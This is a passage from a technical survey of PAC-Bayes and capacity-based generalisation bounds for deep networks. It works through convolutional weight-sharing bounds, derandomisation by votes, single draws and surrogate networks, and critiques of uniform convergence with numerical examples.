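where hᵢ is the width of layer i and d_eff(i) is the effective dimension of the signals entering it, which counts the directions in which those signals vary substantially. If the signals in the example network occupied about ten directions in each layer, the sum would be 36,000, compared with 1.62 million for the spectral-norm formula, and the penalty before constants would be 0.77.

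Li and Xu prove one bound without further assumptions, but it depends partly on signals measured on the unknown population, so it cannot be computed from the training data alone. Their second bound uses only the training data, but it assumes that the important directions in the sample match those in the population closely enough. They leave open how to verify this condition from properties of the learned features, and suggest splitting the sample as another possible way around the problem.

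## Convolutional networks: what shared weights save

The spectral-norm formula also applies to convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix is very large but consists of copies of a small set of weights. A PAC-Bayes proof that uses this structure gives a bound hundreds of times smaller, although it is still vacuous.

### One layer as a matrix

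The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of square grids called channels. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels on 32 × 32 grids has 65,536 input numbers and 65,536 output numbers. Each output number is a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 patch of positions in all 64 input channels, which takes 576 weights, together called a filter. Each output channel applies its own filter at all 1,024 positions, so the layer has 64 × 576 = 36,864 weights. For simplicity, this example assumes that patches at the edge of the grid wrap round to the opposite side.

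The layer written out as a matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or 4.3 billion entries. Only 576 entries in each row are non-zero, and each filter weight appears 1,024 times, once for each position.

If we put this matrix into the feed-forward formula unchanged, the KL divergence |w|²/2σ² becomes far too large, because |w|² counts every filter weight 1,024 times and σ must be tiny. The proof adds independent noise to all 4.3 billion entries, including the zeros. This noise matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√65,536·σ = 512σ, and σ has to be small enough to keep the resulting change in the network's outputs within the margin.

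### Noise on the filters only

Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, add noise to the filter weights alone and copy it to every position, as the layer does with the weights themselves. For a layer with a input channels, b output channels, q × q filters and an N × N grid, they prove that the noise matrix U satisfies

probability that ‖U‖ ≥ σ(q(√a + √b) + t) is at most 2N²·e^(−t²/2q²).

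The proof uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites each grid as a sum of waves. A convolution never mixes waves of different frequencies, so in these coordinates the large matrix splits into N² separate blocks, one per frequency, each of size b × a. The large matrix's spectral norm is the largest of the blocks' norms. The example has 1,024 blocks of size 64 × 64. Each entry of a block combines nine independent noise values with coefficients of size 1, so its standard deviation is 3σ. A random 64 × 64 matrix with such entries has a norm of about 3(8 + 8)σ = 48σ, and taking the largest of 1,024 blocks adds only a logarithmic term.

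The noise can therefore be 512/48, or about 10.7, times larger, which divides the KL divergence by about 114. Counting each filter weight once instead of 1,024 times divides it by another 1,024. Together these changes make the divergence about 116,000 times smaller, and the penalty, which contains its square root, about 340 times smaller.

The theorem's noise bound omits a factor of 1.4. The proof gives 1.4q(√a + √b), because it bounds the real and imaginary parts of each block separately. The final result still holds because the perturbation lemma requires a constant of about 30 in the formula for σ, and Pitas and colleagues use 42, which is just enough to absorb the missing factor.

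The rest of the argument follows the feed-forward proof, with the same perturbation and margin lemmas. For a network of d convolutional layers it gives

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O( √( (B² C² · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ(‖wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ),

where C = Σ qᵢ(√aᵢ + √bᵢ + √(2 ln(4Nᵢ²d))).

Here Wᵢ is the full matrix of layer i and wᵢ contains its filter weights, each counted once. The published theorem uses the Frobenius norm of Wᵢ instead of the norm of wᵢ, but the KL divergence in the proof involves only the filter weights. The size of the grid now appears only inside a logarithm. A fully connected layer with at most s non-zero weights in each row and column adds 2√s + √(2 ln 2d) to C.

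### Small patches and shared weights

Pitas and colleagues also study a layer with the same small patches but a separate filter at each position. Each row and column of its noise matrix has 576 independent entries, so the norm is again about 2√576·σ = 48σ. They conclude that the bounds with and without weight sharing are similar, contrary to the conventional view of network design.

That conclusion is true of the noise but not of the whole KL divergence, because a layer with 1,024 separate filters of the same size has a sum of squared weights 1,024 times larger than one with shared weights. So in the example, the small patches account for the factor of 114 and the shared weights for the factor of 1,024.

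### The size of the resulting bounds

In a network of ten layers like the one above, with B = γ = 1 and spectral norms of 1, random filters have squared weights that sum to about 16 per layer. With 50,000 training examples, the feed-forward proof gives a penalty of about 2.1 million and the filter version about 4,200. Storing the network's 368,640 weights as 32-bit numbers and applying the finite-class bound gives a penalty of about 9.

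Assuming that every spectral norm is about 1, Pitas and colleagues estimate that the penalty, without constants, is of order √(10⁴/n) for LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, and √(10⁵/n) for the much larger image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16. With 60,000 training digits, the LeNet-5 penalty is about 0.4, but the constants in the proof multiply it by more than 100, which makes the bound uninformative. The filter analysis helped LeNet-5 least, because its filters are large relative to its grids. For real trained networks, whose spectral norms are not close to 1, Pitas and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is "still worse than naive parameter counting".

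Yi and colleagues (2026) derive a related PAC-Bayes bound that replaces the spectral norm with the largest Fourier coefficient of each filter, and the channel and filter sizes with the number of classes K. Their sensitivity matrix includes only K of the frequencies, so for noise at any other frequency it gives a limit of zero on the output change, even if the output does change. The bound is therefore valid only for networks that do not react to the omitted frequencies. Yi and colleagues state a restriction of this kind, and say that other networks need the looser version, which treats all directions alike.

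### Capacity bounds for convolutional networks

Two preprints posted on the same day in 2019 gave capacity bounds that count each filter weight only once. One bound depends on the number of weights and the other on their size.

**Counting weights.** The bound of Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, depends on the number of trainable weights W and on how far training moved them. They measure this movement by β, the sum over layers of the spectral norm of the change in the layer's full matrix. If every layer starts with spectral norm 1, the penalty is, up to constants,

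√( (W(β + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proof covers the space of weights with small balls. Moving the weights by a distance ε changes the loss by at most about e^β·ε/γ, so the balls must be smaller by a factor of e^β/γ, and the logarithm of their number is about W ln(e^β/γ) plus smaller terms. The factor e^β comes from a product over layers, and the logarithm turns it into the sum β, so the bound avoids the product of spectral norms in the formulas of the previous section.

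Long and Sedghi compare their bound with the covering-number bound of Bartlett and colleagues applied to the full matrix. In their example, every layer starts as the identity and training adds 1/q² to each filter weight. With c channels, the older bound contains the factor (c + 1)ᵈ, while theirs grows like c^(3/2)·q·d and does not depend on the size of the image.

Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, adapt the covering-number proof instead. They treat each combination of training image, patch and output channel as a separate data point for one linear function. A layer that applies its filters at 1,024 positions has 1,024 times as many data points, but their covering number depends on the number of points only through a logarithm.

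In a simplified form, the contribution of layer i to their bound is

Tᵢ = (1/γ) · √ωᵢ · ‖wᵢ‖₂,₁ · (product of the other layers' spectral norms),

where ωᵢ is the number of positions left after pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region of the grid. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of the filters. The penalty is (ΣTᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n, up to logarithms. With the full matrix, the (2,1) norm would be 1,024 times larger in the example. Here the corresponding factor is √1,024 = 32 without pooling, and 16 if pooling leaves a 16 × 16 grid.

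The table compares these bounds for the ten-layer network, assuming filters of equal length, no pooling and a weight change of spectral norm 1 in each layer during training. The last column is √(factor/50,000).

| Bound | Main factor | Penalty before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, noise on the full matrix | 4.3 × 10¹² | 9,300 |
| Covering numbers, full matrix | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4,600 |
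| Covering numbers, filters (Ledent and colleagues) | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 145 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise on the filters (Pitas and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 27 |
| Counting weights (Long and Sedghi) | 3.7 × 10⁶ | 8.6 |

All five bounds are vacuous. The informative bounds that researchers have computed for convolutional networks come from numerical methods, which train the prior on part of the data or compress the network.

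In this example the PAC-Bayes filter bound has a smaller main factor than the covering-number bound of Ledent and colleagues, because the noise norm does not grow with the grid, whereas the covering-number bound keeps the factor √ωᵢ. This reverses the ranking for fully connected networks. With equal filters and equal numbers of input and output channels, the two factors match when ωᵢ = 4q², which is 36 positions for 3 × 3 filters. If pooling leaves fewer positions, or if a few filters have most of the weight, the covering-number bound improves relative to the PAC-Bayes bound.

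The weight-counting bound has its largest advantage in deep networks with spectral norms above 1, because the other bounds in the table contain the product of these norms, while this one depends on them only through β. But a norm-based bound does not grow when a layer gains weights that are close to zero. Ledent and colleagues give the example of doubling the resolution of the images and enlarging the filters to match. The filters then have four times as many weights, which raises the weight-counting bound, but their norms and the classifier stay essentially the same.

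Ledent and colleagues also object that the bound of Long and Sedghi stays at √(W/n) or more however little the weights move in training. The objection holds for the formula above, but Long and Sedghi prove a separate version for small β. Its penalty is of order (β/γ)√(W/n) plus a term for δ, so it shrinks as β falls.

Neither Ledent and colleagues nor Long and Sedghi report a non-vacuous bound. Ledent and colleagues trained two-layer networks to classify sequences of 1,000 or 4,000 digits by short patterns hidden in them. Their norm term was several orders of magnitude smaller than the one from Bartlett and colleagues' formula, and it changed much less with sequence length. Long and Sedghi trained ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap between training and test error rose with the product Wβ. When they added channels, W grew but β fell, and the gap hardly changed.

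### Bounds that do not need shared weights

A third capacity bound takes advantage only of the small patches. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) bound the Rademacher complexity in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* by ρ, the product of the filters' Frobenius norms, divided by √n and multiplied by factors for depth and patch size. If a layer has different filters at different positions, only the largest of their norms enters ρ, so the bound does not increase when the weights are no longer shared. They suggest that small patches, rather than weight sharing, are the main reason convolutional networks generalise well.

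Galanti and colleagues tested the bound on two classes of CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, using a five-layer network with about 247,000 weights. With more than 10,000 training images, ρ/√n fell below 1. The full bound is larger, since the depth factor alone would multiply this number by at least 6. Training also fixed the Frobenius norm of every layer except the last at 0.1. In the ten-layer network above, where each filter norm is 4, ρ would be 4¹⁰, or about a million. Galanti and colleagues say that their bounds are not practical in general, but that on simple problems they are much closer to the true error than earlier bounds.

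Work from 2025 has not changed this conclusion for norm-based bounds. Ledent and Alves extend their bound for low-rank weight matrices to convolutional layers, again counting each filter weight once. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes most existing norm-based bounds as vacuous. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says the same for networks with more weights than examples, and adds that such bounds can fall as the true error rises.

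### Other symmetries

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, meaning that if an image shifts by one position, the layer's output shifts with it. Researchers have also built layers equivariant to rotations and reflections. Each additional symmetry forces more of the weights to be equal. If the total number of features stays fixed, a layer for a group of eight rotations has an eighth as many distinct weights as an unconstrained layer.

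Behboodi et al. (2022), in *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, extend the filter-noise argument to equivariant networks. A generalised Fourier transform splits each layer into blocks, one for each basic way features can transform under the symmetry. They put noise only on the free weights in each block. The bound then divides each block's squared Frobenius norm by the block's dimension, just as the shared filter weights above count once.

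Their estimate of the noise norm is looser than that of Pitas and colleagues. If a type of feature occurs m times in the input and m times in the output, they estimate the norm as at most about √5·m·σ, ignoring logarithms and a small constant, while a random m × m matrix has a norm of about 2√m·σ. For m = 64 these are 143σ and 16σ. Their generalisation bound is therefore guaranteed to improve on the feed-forward formula only if the features are varied enough. When all types have the same dimension and occur equally often, m must be smaller than the number of types times their dimension.

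In experiments on synthetic data with rotation and reflection symmetry, the bound followed the measured generalisation error as the symmetry group grew, while the unchanged feed-forward formula did not. However, the bound was larger than the feed-forward formula and did not fall as the training set grew. Behboodi and Cesa attribute part of the excess to the coarse norm estimate. The bound can help choose between symmetry groups for a fixed training set, but it gives no useful guarantee on the error.

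The more general results on symmetry compare KL divergences without computing them for a particular network. Lyle and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a known symmetry. Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, leaves their PAC-Bayes bound unchanged. Averaging features over the transformations never increases the KL divergence, even when the average covers only a random sample of them. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* proves a similar result for equivariant classifiers. The result does not require a symmetric data distribution, and it extends to non-compact symmetry groups, such as shifts of unlimited size.

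## From a noisy network to the trained network itself

The margin lemma extends a PAC-Bayes bound to the trained network, but in the proofs above it allowed so little noise that every result was vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.161 allows far more noise, but it covers only the noisy network. Several other methods give guarantees closer to the trained network. Depending on the method, the guarantee covers a vote, a single random draw or the trained network itself.

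The examples below all use Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network with 600 hidden units. Its noisy version has a training error of 0.028 on 55,000 images and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats.

### The vote over noisy copies

For any network, not only linear classifiers, the error of a majority vote is at most twice the average error of its voters. This gives a bound of 0.322 for the vote over noisy copies of the 600-unit network. An exact vote is deterministic, but in practice one approximates it by running many copies on each input, which multiplies the computation needed for every prediction.

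For a linear classifier, the vote is the same as the noiseless classifier, but with hidden layers the two can differ. Suppose a network has ten ReLU units that each receive the input 1 through a weight uⱼ, and its score is the sum of their outputs minus 1. If every uⱼ is 0, the score is −1 and the network predicts the negative class. If noise of standard deviation 1 is added to each uⱼ, ReLU turns the negative draws into 0 and keeps the positive ones, so each unit outputs 0.4 on average and the average score is about +3. About 97% of the noisy copies predict the positive class, and so does their vote. A guarantee for the vote therefore does not apply to the original network.

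Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give an exact relation between the two. Let b be the average error of the noisy copies on inputs that the fixed network w gets wrong, and a their average error on inputs that it gets right. Then L(Q) = b·L(w) + a·(1 − L(w)), and if b and a differ,

L(w) = (L(Q) − a)/(b − a).

For a majority vote, b is at least 1/2 and a is at least 0, so L(w) is at most twice L(Q). If b were 0.9 and a were 0.02, a noisy risk of 0.05 would mean a risk of 0.034 for the fixed network. But for a network with hidden layers, b has no lower limit above 0. If the correct label in the ten-unit example is positive, b is about 0.03, and L(w) could be more than 30 times L(Q).

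Estimating b from the training data does not solve this. Leblanc and Germain prove a PAC-Bayes bound for b, but the bound's sample size is the number of training examples that w misclassifies, which is close to zero for most trained networks. The bound also requires choosing w before seeing the data.

They therefore apply the relation to weighted votes over a fixed set of classifiers, where the weights alone give a lower limit on b. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the vote is wrong only when the first classifier is wrong, so b is at least 0.7 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.43. On the ADULT data set, the method lowered the bound from 46.9% to 23.2% with almost no change in test error. On CODRNA, the bound fell from 40.2% to 24.7%, but the test error rose from 12.0% to 23.6%, because the method tightens the bound by concentrating the weight on a few classifiers. A VC bound for the same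 kind of vote gave 78.9% on ADULT and 38.8% on CODRNA.

Other refinements of the factor of two use the fact that a vote cancels mistakes that its members do not share. The second-order bound is four times the probability that two independent draws are both wrong, so it is tighter than the factor of two when this probability is less than half the average error. But a guarantee for pairs of draws has twice the KL divergence. For the 600-unit network, the second-order bound would be about 0.68 even if no two copies made the same mistake. The binomial bound uses N draws, which multiplies the divergence by N. It would be vacuous for this network with N = 100, as in the experiments of *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026).

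### One random draw, kept for good

Instead of drawing new weights for every prediction, one can draw a single weight vector from Q after training and keep it. Bounds for such a draw are called disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret proved the earliest ones in 2007, and Rivasplata and colleagues gave a general form in 2020. In the kl form that Bastian and colleagues use, with probability at least 1−δ over both the training sample and the draw of w from Q,

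kl(L̂(w) || L(w)) ≤ (ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The risks are those of the one drawn network, and the logarithm of the density ratio at w replaces its average, the KL divergence.

The proof is shorter than the ordinary theorem's. Let g(w) = n·kl(L̂(w)||L(w)). As before, the average of e^g over samples and draws from P is at most 2√n. Averaging any quantity under P gives the same result as multiplying it by P(w)/Q(w) and averaging under Q, so the average of e^g·P(w)/Q(w) over samples and draws from Q is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, this product exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

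The ordinary theorem holds for all posteriors at once, while this one holds only for the posterior returned by a training procedure fixed in advance. The procedure may still search for a good Q, as long as the search ends before a network is drawn from Q. The user may draw k networks and keep the best one by allowing each draw a failure probability of δ/k. This adds only ln k to the penalty, or 4.6 nats for 100 draws.

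**Why the cost is small.** Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, centred at w₀ and w. If the draw is w + ε, the log density ratio is

|w − w₀|²/2σ² + ε·(w − w₀)/σ².

The first term is the KL divergence. The second is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation |w − w₀|/σ, which equals √(2KL). For a divergence of 5,144 nats, the standard deviation is about 101 nats, or 2% of the divergence. If the noise level varies between weights but never exceeds the prior's, the standard deviation is at most √(2KL). A draw two standard deviations above the average would raise the bound for the 600-unit network only from 0.161 to about 0.165, if the drawn network had the average training error.

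Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, found that this random term makes the bound hard to minimise during training. Their version replaces the log ratio with the Rényi divergence of order α, a relative of the KL divergence that depends on the whole distributions and not on the draw. For two Gaussians of equal width it is exactly α times the KL divergence. In the kl form, the penalty becomes

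(α·KL + (2 + 1/(α−1))·ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n))/n, for any α > 1 fixed in advance.

They estimate that derandomisation adds about 0.002 for 5,000 examples, α = 2 and δ = 0.05. That figure covers only the additional confidence terms, relative to a bound that already uses the Rényi divergence. Compared with the ordinary theorem, α = 2 also doubles the KL term, which would raise the bound for the 600-unit network to about 0.247. With α = 1.03, the bound would be about 0.166, because the divergence is only 3% larger and the confidence terms add about 150 nats.

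Bastian and colleagues tested both versions on weighted votes, drawing one set of voting weights instead of one network. The bounds for a single draw were slightly looser than those for a vote that redraws its weights at every prediction. Both kinds of bound were much tighter than the factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds, which became vacuous on one data set. As expected, the log-ratio version was tighter than the Rényi version with α = 1.5.

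A network drawn from Q differs from the trained network, whose weights are the centre of Q. A typical draw lies about σ√W from that centre, which for 471,000 weights is 686 times σ, the noise on a single weight. In this example, the noise raises the test error from 0.018 to about 0.034.

Putting the centre itself into the formula gives a finite number, since the log density ratio at ε = 0 is the KL divergence, but the guarantee may not hold there. It may fail for a set of draws with total probability δ, and the centre alone has probability zero, so it may belong to that set.

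### Networks that equal their own average

For some architectures, one can compute the average output of the noisy network exactly. Consider one layer of hidden units that output +1 or −1 according to the sign of v·x, and draw each unit's weights v from N(u, I). The probability that the unit outputs +1 is Φ(u·x/|x|), so its average output is

2Φ(u·x/|x|) − 1 = erf(u·x/(√2·|x|)),

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function between −1 and 1. If the final score is a weighted sum of these units with weights fixed in advance, the average score F(x) of all noisy sign networks is the score of one fixed network with erf units. A user can train and deploy that network directly.

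For this network, the step from noisy to fixed can be exact. Suppose the absolute output weights sum to 1, so that every score lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is (1 − yF(x))/2. This loss is linear in the score, so its average over the noise equals the loss of the average score. A PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy sign network therefore applies unchanged to the erf network.

The bound becomes looser again for the 0–1 loss. When the fixed network is wrong, yF(x) is at most 0 and the linear loss is at least 1/2, so the error is at most twice the linear loss. The linear loss is also positive for correct predictions whose score is below 1. If yF(x) were 0.8 on every training example, the empirical linear loss would be 0.1 and the bound on the error would exceed 0.2, although the network made no training errors.

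Exact averaging is difficult in deeper networks because the average output of a second hidden layer depends on all 2ʰ sign patterns that the h units below it can produce. A compromise is to average the output layer exactly and sample the layers below, which removes only part of the noise. Letarte and colleagues proved a generalisation bound for a deterministic network with sign activations in 2019, and Biggs and Guedj published related work on averaged networks in 2021. Leblanc and Germain see the need for such specific architectures as the main limitation of both. A later bound by Biggs and Guedj uses a margin loss.

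An ordinary network can also come close to the average of many networks without any special activation. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, studies the set of all networks that fit the training data. As both the width and the normalised margin go to infinity, these networks concentrate around a single function that approximates their combined prediction. This suggests that a wide network with a large margin will behave like the combined prediction, but the result describes a limit and doesn't quantify how close a particular network comes.

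### Sensitivity measured on the data

The spectral-norm proof in the section on feed-forward networks bounds how much noise can change the network's outputs on every possible input. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) instead starts from how much the outputs on the training data actually change when noise is added.

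In the earlier example with three layers of 600 units, the change in a score for a fixed input has a standard deviation of at most about √3·σ, and the margin lemma allows a change of up to 0.25. With 60,000 training images and ten classes, it is enough to keep five standard deviations within that limit, so σ can be about 0.029 instead of 0.00011. The KL divergence would then fall from 13 billion nats to about 180,000. The bound would still be vacuous, because the penalty would be about 1.2 with the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem.

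One difficulty with turning such an estimate into a proof is that the margin lemma also requires the outputs to be stable on new examples, so low sensitivity on the training set has to carry over to the population. Nagarajan and Kolter treat the conditions for low sensitivity as properties that generalise, and bound how often those conditions fail on new data.

The other difficulty comes from ReLU. The estimate of √3·σ assumes that the network responds almost linearly to the noise, which holds only while no unit switches on or off. A unit whose input is close to zero switches under very little noise, so Nagarajan and Kolter assume that the inputs to the units are not too small on the training data. This assumption lets their bound avoid the product of spectral norms, but the bound becomes large when some unit's input is close to zero. In the example above, a typical unit's input is only about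 0.04, so noise of 0.029 would switch many units, and the estimate of 180,000 nats is optimistic.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves that margin-based derandomisation cannot give a smaller bound than uniform convergence over the functions that training is likely to return.

### A certified stand-in

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the trained network's error through a second network, called a surrogate, which has its own guarantee. They leave the trained network unchanged and do not analyse its weights.

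1. **Certify the surrogate.** Find a network h whose population risk L(h) has a good upper bound, by any method.
2. **Measure disagreement.** Run h and the trained network f on m examples that neither used in training, and count how often their predicted labels differ. This requires no true labels. A binomial confidence interval turns the count into an upper bound on the probability that they disagree on a new example.
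3. **Add the two.** Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must disagree, so

L(f) ≤ L(h) + probability that f and h disagree.

The surrogate can also be a noisy network. L(h) then becomes the noisy risk L(Q), and the disagreement is an average over draws from Q. The final guarantee still covers the fixed network f. Its probability is over the training sample, the unlabelled examples and, for a noisy surrogate, the draws used to estimate the averages.

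Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for CIFAR-10. The table gives their upper bounds on the error of each unmodified network, at 99% confidence.

| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed to a few dozen bytes of changes to a pretrained network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
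| Trained on a small, selected set of examples (Pick-To-Learn algorithm) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Noisy network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| No surrogate, norm-based capacity bound of Galanti and colleagues | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| *Test error of the network itself* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

All four surrogates give informative bounds, while the norm-based capacity bound for the same networks is vacuous by many orders of magnitude. The tightest result comes from a test-set bound on a surrogate built using only part of the data, and does not use PAC-Bayes, compression or capacity theory.

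On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy surrogate was 14.0%, and disagreement with the target added another 14.1 percentage points. The surrogate's test error was 11.3%, about twice the target's, so the two had to disagree by at least 5.5 points. A surrogate that is less accurate than the target weakens the bound twice, because its mistakes count in its own risk and again whenever the target gets the same example right. The PAC-Bayes surrogates had very small KL divergences, below 5 nats, because Bazinet and colleagues had pretrained them on part of the data.

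The method is useful mainly when fresh examples have no labels. The MNIST experiment set aside about 10,800 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, a network with a 0.5% error rate would get a test-set bound of about 0.7%, compared with 1.8% from the best surrogate. For CIFAR-10, with 9,000 images, the two bounds would be about 6.4% and 17.4%.

Another version trains the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled examples. Because the disagreement is then measured on the same examples, the bound includes a penalty for the choice of surrogate twice, once for its risk and once for the disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues used this version for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. For a loss of at most 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010.

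Disagreement can also compare two networks when neither has a useful guarantee. Bazinet and colleagues reduced each weight in both language models to 4 bits and bounded the resulting change in error by about 2 percentage points.

### From most randomness to least

The table applies the methods to the 600-unit MNIST network, ordered by how much randomness remains when the network is used. The bound for one draw assumes that the draw has average training error and a log density ratio two standard deviations above the mean. Dziugaite and Roy did not measure disagreement, but it must lie between 0.016 and 0.052 because the trained and noisy networks have test errors of 0.018 and 0.034. The last row adds this range to the PAC-Bayes bound, plus a small allowance for error in estimating disagreement from 10,000 unlabelled images.

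| What the guarantee covers | Randomness in use | Extra requirement | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy network | New weights for each prediction | None | 0.161 |
| One drawn network | One draw, then fixed | Q comes from a procedure fixed in advance | about 0.165 |
| Vote over noisy copies | None, if the vote is exact | Many copies for each prediction | 0.322 |
| Trained network, by disagreement | None | Unlabelled examples kept out of training | 0.18 to 0.22 |

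Reducing randomness does not always loosen the bound. The vote has the largest bound in the table, even though the disagreement method covers the trained network itself, which is what most users want. The disagreement method needs extra data to do this. Without it, a guarantee for the trained network has to come from a margin argument, which gives vacuous bounds in the examples above, or from an architecture whose average can be computed exactly. Keeping one random draw barely loosens the bound, but the user then has to accept the lower accuracy of a noisy network.

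## How the bounds behave on trained networks as width and data grow

The norm-based bounds above are vacuous for realistic networks, but they could still be useful if their size is only an artefact of the proof and they correctly show which networks generalise better. A bound is tight if it is close to the true error, and predictive if it rises and falls with the error as the width, the amount of data or the training method changes. Multiplying every bound by 1,000 would make them all vacuous without changing how they rank networks. Conversely, Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on MNIST were non-vacuous but did not rank the networks correctly.

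### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how norm-based bounds change with the number of training examples n. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, using a batch size of 1. They stopped training each network when 99% of its training images had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data fitted their data equally well. They then computed the spectral-norm PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues and the covering-number bound of Bartlett and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithms.

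As the training set size n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error to about 37% of its former value and makes the bounds at least 4.7 times as large.

Both formulas divide by √n, so they would shrink with more data if the norms stayed the same. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their random starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Measuring weights from their starting values instead of from zero removed an unwanted growth with width, but not the growth with data. The VC bound shrinks like 1/√n because the number of weights does not depend on the data.

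Nagarajan and Kolter tried several changes to the bounds. Choosing a better reference point than the starting weights would not help, because the distance between two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also grew with n. Replacing the margin of 10 with the median margin still left the bounds growing like n^0.48, even though half of the training images then count as errors.

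The result depends on the training settings, as the table shows.

| Network and training | Bounds change like | Test error changes like |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units per layer, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 |
| Same task, batch size 32 | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.07 at best | n^−0.35 |

With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell as the number of training images n grew, but only about half as fast as the error. With batch size 1, the bounds grew with n at different widths, like n^0.94 with 128 units per layer and n^0.79 with 2,000. At a fixed 16,384 training images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

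### A linear classifier with a small error and a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no choice of norm would help. Their criticism applies to uniform convergence, the method of showing that population and empirical risk are close for every function in a class at once. VC, Rademacher and covering-number bounds all use it. To make the bound as tight as possible, they restricted the class to the classifiers that the training algorithm returns on typical samples.

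In their example, each input has a short signal part and a long noise part, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise part has D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, which sets the weight vector to the sum of y times the input over all training examples. This sum is 2nu on the signal part and the sum of yᵢzᵢ on the noise part, where zᵢ is the noise of example i.

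Suppose D = 1,024n. The classifier is right when y times its score is positive, and this quantity behaves as follows:

- **On a new example**, the signal contributes 4 and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1. The population risk is about 0.00003.
- **On a training example**, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
- **On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed**, the same term subtracts 32. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

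Let S be the training sample and S′ the same sample with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, S and S′ are equally likely. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier. The chance that either S or S′ is excluded is at most 2δ, so for most samples the bound must hold on both. It must then allow for a classifier with a population risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1, which makes the bound at least 1 minus the population risk.

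The usual Rademacher bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The normalised margin γ in this example is about 1.06/√n, so the penalty 2/(γ√n) is about 1.9 however large the sample is.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network after ordinary training. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n as the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to about 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new sample again had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it.

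### PAC-Bayes bounds converted to a fixed network

The kl form of a PAC-Bayes bound is small only if the noisy network's empirical and population risks are close, whichever is larger. It therefore limits the gap in both directions, as a uniform convergence bound does, even though people use it only as an upper limit on the population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter use this in an appendix to extend their result to two ways of converting the bound into one for a fixed network. One uses the margin lemma, and the other adds the amount by which noise changes the network's risk.

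Suppose such a conversion gave a small bound for the classifier trained on S. The posterior depends only on this classifier and the prior is fixed, so the KL divergence is the same whether we compute the empirical risk on S or S′. The theorem would then also hold on S′, and the noisy classifier would have to make few errors there. But both conversions need noise that barely changes the classifier's behaviour, and the classifier gets all of S′ wrong. The KL divergence must therefore be large.

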